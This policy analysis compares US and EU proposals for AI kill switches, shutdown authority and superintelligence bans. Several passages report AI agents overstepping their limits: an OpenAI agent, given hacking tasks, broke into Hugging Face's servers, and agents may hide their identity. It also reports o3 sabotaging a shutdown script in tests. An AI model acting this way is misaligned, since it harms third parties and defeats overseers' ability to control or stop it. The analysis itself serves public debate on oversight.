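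Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsors the AI Emergency Button Act. He warned that a model able to improve itself repeatedly might, in the worst case, escape effective human control. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate act quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the bill without a majority voting against it.

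Paul thought an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. H.R. 9917 mostly avoids this problem with its cost and revenue tests, though the bill could still cover a very large medical software company that built its product on one of the most expensive models. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

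The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Gottheimer and Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for discovering AI agents on a network, checking who built them, monitoring what they do and cutting off their access. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quoted Gottheimer comparing agents to cars, which need licence plates so that the police can find out who is responsible for them.

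This could have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. But an agent that breaks into a server may hide or falsify its identity. The standards would probably help most with agents that employees or suppliers have installed without telling anyone. The institute's standards are also normally voluntary unless another law or a contract makes them binding.

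A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator was working and had set clear rules.

Unlike a kill switch, a ban doesn't depend on anyone noticing misbehaviour in time, but its weakness is how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, quoted by WLRN, includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", which is a lower bar than the usual definition. A court would have to decide which humans and which tasks to compare them on. The sponsors also want to ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Read literally, that could cover OpenAI's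 o3, which sabotaged a shutdown script in Palisade's 2025 tests but which few people would call superintelligent.

Opponents also argue that a US ban would not stop other countries. Lawler said that if the United States slowed down while others sped up, "we get someone else's AI." This is a strong objection to a ban in one country but a weaker one to an international agreement that included China.

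### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already requires companies to assess their most powerful models for four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-copying among the possible sources.

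The list therefore allows for both views. A company that signs the code must consider what its model might help a criminal do and what the model might do on its own, then decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. H.R. 9917 does not require anyone to assess a model before something goes wrong.

The code's reporting deadlines are also shorter for some incidents. A company has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days to report that it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the five-day rule, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 25 July instead of 4 August.

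Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission can fine a company and require it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. They might not have applied to the main model anyway, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't stop a company from running it in its own laboratory.

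### Who should hold the switch

Kennedy wants the companies that own the models to control the kill switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raised a similar concern about H.R. 9917, pointing out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

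Under both bills, the company's own staff would turn the system off. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained that H.R. 9917 would not give Homeland Security a shutdown button or direct access to a company's servers. Kennedy and Lieu disagree about whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

Companies can act faster because they run the systems and see the alerts first. A government might also abuse the power to order shutdowns, for instance by shutting down a model whose maker had criticised the president. H.R. 9917 would offer some protection, since a company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the company would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would be reviewing the department's own order, and a request left unanswered for five days would fail.

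Companies may also decide badly, because a shutdown costs them money. A government order would be most useful if a company knew about a danger and refused to stop. The problem in July was somewhat different. OpenAI failed to recognise what its agents were doing, then began stopping them without an order on the day of the decisive alert. The case for the government's power therefore rests more on future emergencies than on the attack that made the bill famous.

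Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the mandate. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argued that the government would very probably be unable to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that companies might meet the minimum standard and stop competing on safety. The timeline of the July attack supports his point about speed. His claim that the attacking system "was directed to do something, and then did it" is less convincing, because OpenAI had directed its agents to solve hacking tasks, not to enter Hugging Face's servers.

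Satya Nadella's support gives the emergency brake an important industry ally, but his proposal that an "authorised person" should be able to use it leaves open who would authorise that person. Gates, who prefers monitoring, told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough". A critic quoted by Computer Weekly similarly called detection "the real bottleneck" and said that no US order could reach open or foreign copies of a model. The same critic warned that criminals might try to steal the switch, fake an order or hold the switch for ransom. These risks are a reason to protect the switch carefully and check where orders come from, whoever controls it.

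### What could still pass

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that his bill could pass in the post-election session. He has some Republican support beyond Moran. MeriTalk reported that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, had joined Lieu in October in backing a kill switch and opposing a slowdown, though Lieu doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI package.

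Lieu will be in a stronger position in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Trump could still veto a bill. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and he has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If Lieu has to reintroduce the bill, he could rewrite the exception for testing.
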